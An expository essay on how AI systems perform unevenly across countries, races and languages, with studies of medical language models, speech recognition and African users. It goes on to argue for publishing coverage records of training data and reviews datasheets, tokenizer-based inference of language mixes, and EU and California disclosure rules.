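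The system can work well under the right conditions. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed 7,651 patients through screening at Thai primary care clinics. The model was right for 94.7% of them and retina specialists for 93.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers still advise that any large programme account for local conditions and how clinics work.

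### Changing only the country

A patient's country alone can change a language model's answer to a medical question. Munira and Kabir (2026) studied this in *Does Country Matter?*, using records from a community health survey in Bangladesh. They gave nine facts about each patient, such as age group, diabetes and anaemia, to two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and asked whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.

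Both models correctly classified 156 of the 284 patients when the prompt gave the country as Bangladesh. The researchers then repeated the test on those 156 with 25 other countries, leaving everything else unchanged. Qwen3 still detected all 65 cases of kidney disease when the country was India, China or the United States, but only 57 for France, 51 for Afghanistan and 50 for Norway or Iceland. Mistral never detected fewer than 63, but it wrongly classified 20 of the 91 healthy patients as ill when the country was the United Arab Emirates.

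Munira and Kabir found that a country's effect did not follow its rate of kidney disease, which a model could reasonably take into account. Countries with very different rates often had the same effect. Qwen3, for example, missed almost the same number of patients for Afghanistan and Norway, which have little in common medically.

The experiment isolates the cause much better than a comparison of hospitals does, because the patients, equipment and diagnoses are identical. But it exaggerates the harm, because the researchers kept only patients whom both models had classified correctly, so changing the country could create errors but never correct them. The experiment also varies the prompt, not the training data, so it can't show whether Qwen3 learned these associations from uneven text about different countries.

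### Speech recognition for Black and white Americans

In 2019, five companies offered leading speech recognisers: Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested all five on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They used 2,141 short recordings from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and by length, and compared the output with transcripts made by people. The standard measure is

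word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of words the system got wrong, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words actually spoken. The average was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or about seven errors in a 20-word sentence compared with four. Microsoft's system was the most accurate for both groups (0.27 and 0.15) and Apple's the least (0.45 and 0.23).

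The practical difference is larger than the difference in averages. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the recordings of white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues then tried to find which part of the system was responsible. Speech recognisers at the time generally combined a language model with an acoustic model, which matches sounds to words.

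1. **Vocabulary.** The systems' vocabularies contained 98–99% of the words that each group used, so missing words could not explain the gap.
2. **Word order and grammar.** The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers used three public ones, including GPT-2. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better on average, partly because those speakers used fewer different words. The models did find some features of African American English surprising, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor".
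3. **Sound.** The researchers found 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said exactly the same words.

| System | Errors per 100 words, Black speakers | Errors per 100 words, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28 | 12 |
| IBM | 21 | 10 |
| Amazon | 18 | 8 |
| Google | 17 | 11 |
| Microsoft | 13 | 7 |

Because the words were identical, the difference must have come from the sound of the recordings, which is good evidence that the acoustic models were the source of the problem. Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data, but they could not check this because the companies had not published the data.

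The gap in error rates between Black and white speakers seems to come mainly from how the systems handled African American English. Error rates rose with the number of features of the dialect a speaker used. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used the fewest, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. Some of the gap could still reflect region, since the white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers lived in Rochester, Washington, DC, and Princeville, North Carolina. Recording equipment could also have contributed, because the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape.

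In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues found that speech recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders.

### Newer systems and African speech

The error rates from 2019 are a poor guide to today's systems, but newer systems can still fail in difficult conditions. *Decoding disparities*, published in December 2024, tested four systems on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients at home. The median error rate was 39% for the most accurate system, Amazon's, and 84% for OpenAI's Whisper. Short remarks and overlapping speech caused much of the trouble and led Amazon's system to assign words to the wrong speaker. In such a setting, adding more Black voices to the training data could still leave a system that works badly for everyone.

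Accent and language are both obstacles for African speakers. AfriSpeech-200, a collection of more than 67,000 recordings from 13 African countries, is used to test recognition of English in African accents. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) cites it as evidence that systems still do worse on these accents unless developers adapt the systems to them.

A system can list a language as supported and still fail many of its speakers. ICTworks' *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), an opinion piece from the language organisation CLEAR Global, says that Portuguese speech systems usually target the speech of Portugal or Brazil and fail users in Angola and Mozambique. It also says that recordings often come from young men in cities, and that most models cannot follow speakers who switch between languages. The piece offers practitioners' observations without error rates, but these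 suggest which speakers a test should include.

### The extra work for users

Error rates do not measure what people do about the errors. Oyemike and colleagues use the term "alignment debt" for the extra work users must do when an AI system does not suit their language, culture or circumstances. They surveyed AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, whom they recruited through social media and professional networks. After removing fraudulent and duplicate responses, they had 411 participants, 282 of them in Kenya.

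The researchers sorted the reported problems into four types and could score 385 of the 411. Respondents could report more than one type.

| Type of problem | Share reporting it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | 51.9% | The tool misunderstands an accent or lacks cultural awareness |
| Infrastructural | 43.1% | The tool needs a stronger internet signal or answers slowly |
| Epistemic | 33.8% | The tool gives wrong answers or no sources |
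| Interaction | 14.0% | The user struggles to write prompts that work |

The most common individual complaints were the need for a stronger signal (29.2%) and misunderstood accents or language (29.0%). Of all 411 people, 84.6% checked the tools' answers against another source, most often Google. Those who reported epistemic problems were more likely to check (91.5%) than the rest (80.8%).

It was slightly less common among people with infrastructure problems, though the difference could be due to chance. Oyemike and colleagues suggest this is because checking an answer also requires a connection. If so, the users who have the most trouble correcting a wrong answer are not necessarily those who get the most wrong answers.

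The sample was far from representative of either country's population. About 95% of respondents were under 35, 85% had education beyond secondary school, and 79% used AI every day. Oyemike and colleagues argue that if even these users have problems, others probably have more. That is plausible for rural people with weak connections or little English, though people who use AI less also have fewer chances to encounter its faults.

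All 385 scored respondents had at least one of the four types of problem because the researchers excluded anyone who reported none. The survey also had no comparison group outside Africa. Users in Ohio check AI answers too, so not all of the 84.6% can count as extra work caused by a poor fit with Kenya or Nigeria. Asking the same questions in several countries, and recording the minutes and mobile data people spend on each check, would show how much more time and data some users spend than others.

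## Documenting coverage when the data cannot be shared

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that five companies had trained their speech recognisers on too little audio from Black speakers, but could not check because the companies had not published the data. A table of how many hours came from each group of speakers would have shown whether such audio was scarce, even without the recordings.

### Why datasets stay closed

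Some data can't be shared for privacy reasons. A hospital's patients did not agree to have their X-rays published, and removing their names does not always prevent someone from recognising them. Copyright also limits sharing. A developer that licenses a newspaper's archive usually can't republish it, and one that copied text without permission has a reason not to disclose it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, name copyright lawsuits as an incentive for secrecy, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

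Developers also treat their data as a trade secret. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding good proportions of languages and sources takes many experiments that few organisations can afford. A rival that learned the proportions could therefore save a lot of money. Elon Musk's company xAI claimed more broadly in a lawsuit that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

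Some communities keep data closed to protect their interests. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings to build a speech recogniser for Māori. It kept control of the recordings so that outside companies could not profit from the language without the community's consent.

A summary of a dataset avoids most of these problems because it leaves out the records themselves, such as X-rays or newspaper articles. It can still reveal a trade secret if the secret is the mix of data. A community may also want a say in what others publish about its data.

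### The case for a coverage record

A coverage record is a short public table that lists the groups, places and languages in a dataset and the amount of data from each. Suppose a hospital in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, is considering a speech recogniser whose seller says it supports Swahili. Neither the hospital nor a regulator can tell from this claim whether any of the Swahili in the training data came from Tanzania, because only the seller can see the data.

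A company selling a dataset of recorded phone calls could describe the speakers without sharing any recordings. If the dataset holds a million calls, a table of twenty percentages summarizing who the speakers are reveals almost nothing about any one call.

A record of the data's coverage would be useful because nobody can test a model on everyone. Nwatu and colleagues found no documented dataset for most combinations of country and language task, so someone would often have to build a test first. If the record shows that almost no calls came from Tanzania, the hospital knows to test the model on Tanzanian callers first.

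The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that one purpose of publishing a summary of a model's training data is to help companies that build on the model judge how diverse the data is, so that they can guard against discrimination and protect linguistic and cultural diversity.

The last step of the argument is the most doubtful, because it holds only if a group's share of the data helps predict how well the model will work for that group.

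### Existing formats

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for text and speech datasets in 2018. A data statement specifies the variety of each language, such as "French as spoken in Dakar" rather than just "French". It also gives the speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social position, similar details about the annotators, and the time and place of the speech or writing. Of the formats, it covers language in the most detail. It suits a few hundred interviews much better than a web crawl, because nobody knows the ages of the people whose writing was crawled.

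In the same year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet is a list of questions about why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned it, and who maintains it. One question is whether the dataset is a representative sample of a larger set, for example in its geographic coverage, and how the makers checked this. Another is whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations and, if so, how they are distributed. Datasheets work for any kind of data but have no separate question on language varieties.

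The STANDING Together recommendations (2024) are for health data. Eighteen of the 29 cover what dataset makers should document, including which groups are present, which are missing and why, and how staff recorded attributes such as ethnicity. The other 11 are for people who use the data, who should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm and report how well the model works for each. Unlike the other two formats, STANDING Together links the description of the data to tests of the model.

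All three rely mainly on free text. That leaves room for explanation but makes even two honest documents hard to compare. Many makers also leave out the details that matter here, including the country.

### A sample record

The record below describes an imaginary closed dataset of a million calls to health advice lines in East Africa. A company used the calls to train the speech recogniser that the hospital in Dar es Salaam is considering.

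| Field | Entry | Unknown | How the company got the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, by minutes | English 62%, Swahili 24%, French 9%, other 1% | 4% | Automatic detector, right on 94% of 500 calls that staff checked |
| Caller's country, by calls | Kenya 48%, Uganda 21%, Rwanda 11%, Tanzania 2% | 18% | Country code of the phone number |
| Year of call | 2016–2019 10%, 2020–2023 65%, 2024–2026 25% | 0% | Time stamps |
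| Minutes removed as too noisy | English 8%, Swahili 20%, French 10% | – | Totals before and after the filter |
| Word error rate | Kenya: English 9%, Swahili 14%. Rwanda: French 15%. Tanzania: not tested | – | 400 new calls for each group tested, transcribed by people |

The language row shows that almost a quarter of the audio is in Swahili, but the country row shows that few callers were Tanzanian, and the last row shows that nobody has tested the recogniser on Tanzanian speakers. The hospital therefore knows to run that test before buying. If it had seen only the language row, it might have concluded that the recogniser was suitable.

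The share of callers whose country is unknown limits what readers can conclude from the record. If all these callers were Tanzanian, Tanzania's share would be 20% instead of 2%. A company that left them out and rescaled the rest to 100% would hide this uncertainty. The method of assigning countries also matters, because a Tanzanian with a Kenyan phone counts as Kenyan.

The filter row shows that the noise filter removed Swahili audio at two and a half times the rate of English, perhaps because more Swahili speakers called on poor lines. The company may be able to fix this. If people will use the recogniser on poor lines, it should have been trained on those calls.

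### What companies publish

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators in the latest edition of their index, from December 2025. Five indicators cover properties of the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas and sources, whether any third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could recreate it. Companies averaged 15% on these five, the lowest score for any topic. Eight scored zero, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

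IBM scored all five points. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored one, for size. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, scored two, one of them for size. So at most two of the 13 companies disclosed the mix of languages in their training data.

None of the index's 100 indicators is about which countries the training data covers. Some are about where a model's users are and where paid data workers live, but a company could earn a perfect score without naming any country its web text came from.

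The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter. The differences between companies are more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. But IBM may have less to lose from disclosure, because it sells mainly to businesses and does not make the most advanced models.

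The model cards that companies publish with new models give little detail about training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reproduces what OpenAI, Google and Mistral wrote about the training data for models released in late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The passages on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are very brief, and none of the three companies provided close to the detail that European rules require. In mid-2026, Maynard, who compiles such disclosures on a personal blog, found that Anthropic still described its training content in a paragraph of prose.

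### Inferring the language mix from a tokenizer

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a language mix without the developer's help. Many companies publish their tokenizer's list of merges so that customers can predict their bills. Each merge joined the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens remaining in the sample of text used to build the tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues showed that outsiders can infer the mix of languages in that sample from the order of the merges.

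An invented example shows how. Suppose the builder used only English and Spanish text. In English, "th" occurs 30 times per 1,000 letters and "de" 8 times. In Spanish, "th" never occurs and "de" occurs 25 times. If the tokenizer merged "de" before "th", then "de" must have been at least as frequent in the mix. With α as the share of English,

8α + 25(1 − α) ≥ 30α

so α is at most 25/47, or about 53%. Every later merge adds more constraints of this kind. In general, if the tokenizer merged pair *m* at some step, then for every other pair *p* available at that step,

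Σ αᵢ *c*ᵢ(*m*) ≥ Σ αᵢ *c*ᵢ(*p*)

where *c*ᵢ counts how often a pair occurs in a sample of language *i* after the earlier merges. Hayase and colleagues' own samples never match the builder's text exactly, so no set of shares satisfies every constraint. A program finds the shares that break them by the smallest total amount.

To measure the method's accuracy, the researchers built hundreds of tokenizers from known mixes of data. The typical errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.

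| Test | Typical error per language | Error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 112 languages, samples from the same source as the tokenizer's text | 0.01 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 languages, samples from the same source | 0.01 points | 12 points |
| 10 languages, tokenizer built from web text, samples from Wikipedia | 1.7 points | 12 points |

The last row is closer to real use, because outsiders don't know where a company's text came from. An error of 1.7 points is small for English but larger than the share of most languages. The method could therefore tell a mostly English mix from a multilingual one, but it could not show whether Khmer was present if the samples fit this badly.

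The method gave plausible results on real tokenizers. It estimated that 99% of the text used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was English, which fits OpenAI's statement that it had filtered the model's data to English. The estimated non-English share was 3% for GPT-3.5 and 39% for GPT-4o. The most common non-English languages in GPT-4o's mix were French (2.9%), Russian (2.8%) and Spanish (2.8%), while Hindi made up 1.4%.

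But developers can build a tokenizer from different text than they train the model on. Meta reported that a little over 5% of Llama 3's training data was high-quality non-English text. For the tokenizer, Meta took the first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. Hayase and colleagues estimate that 48% of the text behind the added merges was non-English. Treating that estimate as the non-English share of the training data would make Llama 3 seem far more multilingual than it was.

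A developer can also keep the same tokenizer after changing its training data. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so researchers can't use it to tell whether or how OpenAI's data changed between the two. Other developers keep their tokenizers secret. Hayase and colleagues could analyse the tokenizer for Anthropic's first two generations of Claude, but not the one for Claude 3, which is closed.

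The mix of languages in training data is also a poor guide to which countries the data covers. Decoupes and colleagues tested ten language models using tokenizers and questions about geographic knowledge, and found that they overrepresented Western countries and underrepresented parts of Africa, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. They also found that the regions most vulnerable to natural disasters were often among the poorly covered ones.

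### The European rules

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and take account of the geographical setting. Providers must also look for gaps in the data. Article 10 does not name language, but a system that handles speech could hardly meet the standard without considering it. Providers put the evidence in technical files for the authorities, so buyers and the public may never see it.

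Article 10 is not yet in force. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about the contact point they were supposed to set up by August 2025.

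Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to publish a summary of their training content using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

- **Language.** Providers must describe the languages in the training data, with particular attention to the EU's official languages. They do not have to give shares.
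- **Geography.** Providers must describe regional or demographic features of the data as a whole only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable. For pages that a provider's own crawlers collected, the description should include geographical, linguistic and demographic characteristics, again without shares.

The Commission left out the exact mix of sources to protect trade secrets, and the size bands are so wide that a text dataset of 2 billion tokens falls in the same band as one of 9 trillion. For commercially licensed data, a provider states only that it has such data and whether it is text, images or something else, so an archive of Ghanaian newspapers would look the same as an archive of American ones.

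Providers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its kind that they used. They need only describe smaller datasets in general terms. A collection of Khmer text would almost never exceed 3%.

Providers must list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, ranked by the amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer). This requirement is meant for copyright owners, but it may be the most useful one for an outside auditor, who could sort the domains by country code. Sorting would not place .com and .net addresses, which is also a problem with Common Crawl. The list also leaves out small sites, which may supply most of the text in small languages.

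### What the summaries contain

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They graded each document on 242 points, such as whether a field was complete and clear.

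One of the four came from SpeakLeash, a Polish project that makes the language model Bielik. SpeakLeash used an optional field to explain that its data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two small languages of Poland. Kashubian speakers can learn from this that their language is in the data, which is more than most developers disclose, but not how much Kashubian the model was trained on.

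Bielik's summary has a bigger gap. SpeakLeash made the model by fine-tuning one from Mistral, and under the Commission's notice, a company that modifies a model reports only the data it added. The original provider's summary should cover the rest, but Blankvoort and colleagues could not find one from Mistral. Readers could therefore learn about the Polish data SpeakLeash added, but not about the much larger body of text used to train the original model.

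The grades do not measure coverage. Bria, which makes image generators, got an A for usefulness with a summary that had to disclose little because all its data was licensed. Apertus, the open Swiss model, got the highest grades, but outsiders can study its languages in other ways. Phi-4 got the lowest. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by writing in the model's document that it follows all laws on personal information.

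More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had each published at least one, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Many were very hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, and the lab found others by accident. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists models whose summaries the lab could not find, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

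The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

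### California's law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court ruling that the summary must address twelve topics, including the sources of the data, the number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. Language and geography are not among the twelve. Developers must describe the general characteristics of unlabelled data and could mention languages there, but they can comply without doing so.

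xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law destroys trade secrets and violates its constitutional rights, including free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports the judge's reason: xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional. Developers therefore had to comply while the case continued. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from a policy group that supports the law, expected a decision by the end of 2026.

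According to Lawfare, laws requiring disclosure raise free-speech questions, and whether a court upholds them can depend on how strictly it examines them. A US law requiring developers to publish the share of their training data from each language or country would probably be challenged on the same grounds.

| Rule | Language coverage | Geographic coverage | Who sees the result | Status, December 2026 |
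|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Not named | Data must suit the place of use | Authorities | Delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Description, no shares | Description, partly conditional, no shares | Everyone | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Not required | Not required | Everyone | In force since January 2026, challenged in court |

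None of these rules would produce the sample record above. Article 53 comes closest, and the Commission could change its template without a new law, because its notice provides for reviews.

### Objections to publishing coverage

**A group's share of the training data can be a poor predictor of accuracy.** Alloula and colleagues found that women's share of chest X-rays made almost no difference to accuracy. A buyer who judged models by these shares might reject a good one, and a developer who knew this might add low-quality text in small languages just to raise their shares.

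This is a good argument against ranking models by their coverage records, but a weaker one against using a record to choose tests. When a developer has tested a model only on a held-back part of its own data, the record shows which groups the test results do not cover, whether or not a group's share of the data predicts the model's accuracy for that group.

**Small counts can identify people.** Suppose a hospital's record lists four patients from Burundi with a rare disease, and the next version lists three. Anyone who knows that a Burundian neighbour withdrew from the study learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

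Differential privacy, the standard protection, adds random noise to each count before it is published. With one common kind of noise, the chance that a published count is wrong by more than *k* is e^(−ε*k*). The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. If ε is 0.5, the error averages 2 and exceeds 10 less than 1% of the time. A count of four patients might be published as two or seven, which hides the neighbour's withdrawal. Noise of this size would hardly change a count of 240,000.

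Differential privacy guarantees that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. This bound applies when each person adds at most one to the count. Someone who called an advice line 50 times would need more protection, so the publisher should count callers instead of calls, or limit how many calls each person contributes. The risk also adds up across tables, so five tables with an ε of 0.5 each have a total ε of 2.5 and a factor of about 12.

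Noise hides the exact size of very small groups, but this matters little to a buyer, because a group with three or twelve people in a dataset of a million is almost absent either way.

**Companies can easily make their coverage records look good, and the records are hard to verify.** A company can report coverage in the most favourable unit, such as the number of languages instead of the amount of text in each. A fixed format would help by requiring every record to state the unit, the method and the share of the data whose coverage is unknown, but it would not stop a company from making up the numbers.

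An auditor could catch large falsehoods without publishing any data. Suppose a company let an auditor count a random sample of 10,000 documents. If a category made up 2% of the data, the auditor's estimate would fall between about 1.7% and 2.3% in 95 of 100 such audits, which is precise enough to expose a company that reported 4%. A published tokenizer allows a rougher check, but only for languages. Without either check, readers mostly have to trust the company's record. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but under the Commission's notice it will not check the training data work by work.

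If a developer spends months of computation finding that Telugu should make up 3% of the training mix, a competitor could copy the published figure without doing that work. This is a strong objection to publishing exact proportions, but a much weaker one to publishing broad bands, such as under 0.01%, 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% and over 10%. A Khmer speaker would learn that the model was trained on almost no Khmer, while a rival would learn only that Telugu's share was between 1% and 10%. A developer could also publish each language's share of the data it collected, before it repeats some languages and cuts others, though those figures would describe the model's training less well.

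### Requiring test results instead

A regulator could require developers to publish error rates for different groups instead of information about the training data. Error rates measure what users care about and reveal no trade secrets. They are also easier to verify, since anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. The AI Act already has a limited version of this requirement for high-risk systems. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include performance on specific groups of people "when appropriate", though the delay also applies to this rule.

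To measure a model's error for each group, someone has to collect a test for every group, and a result can rest on only a handful of cases. Developers can also train on the test if it is public. A high error for one group does not show whether to collect more data, change a filter or fix the marking program.

If a regulator could require developers to report only coverage or error rates by group, error rates with sample sizes would be the better choice, because a model can fail people who are well covered in its data and work for people who are not. Coverage is most useful where no test exists. A developer with no Tanzanian test data cannot report an error rate for Tanzania, but it can report that 2% of the callers in its data were Tanzanian and that it has not tested the system on any of them.
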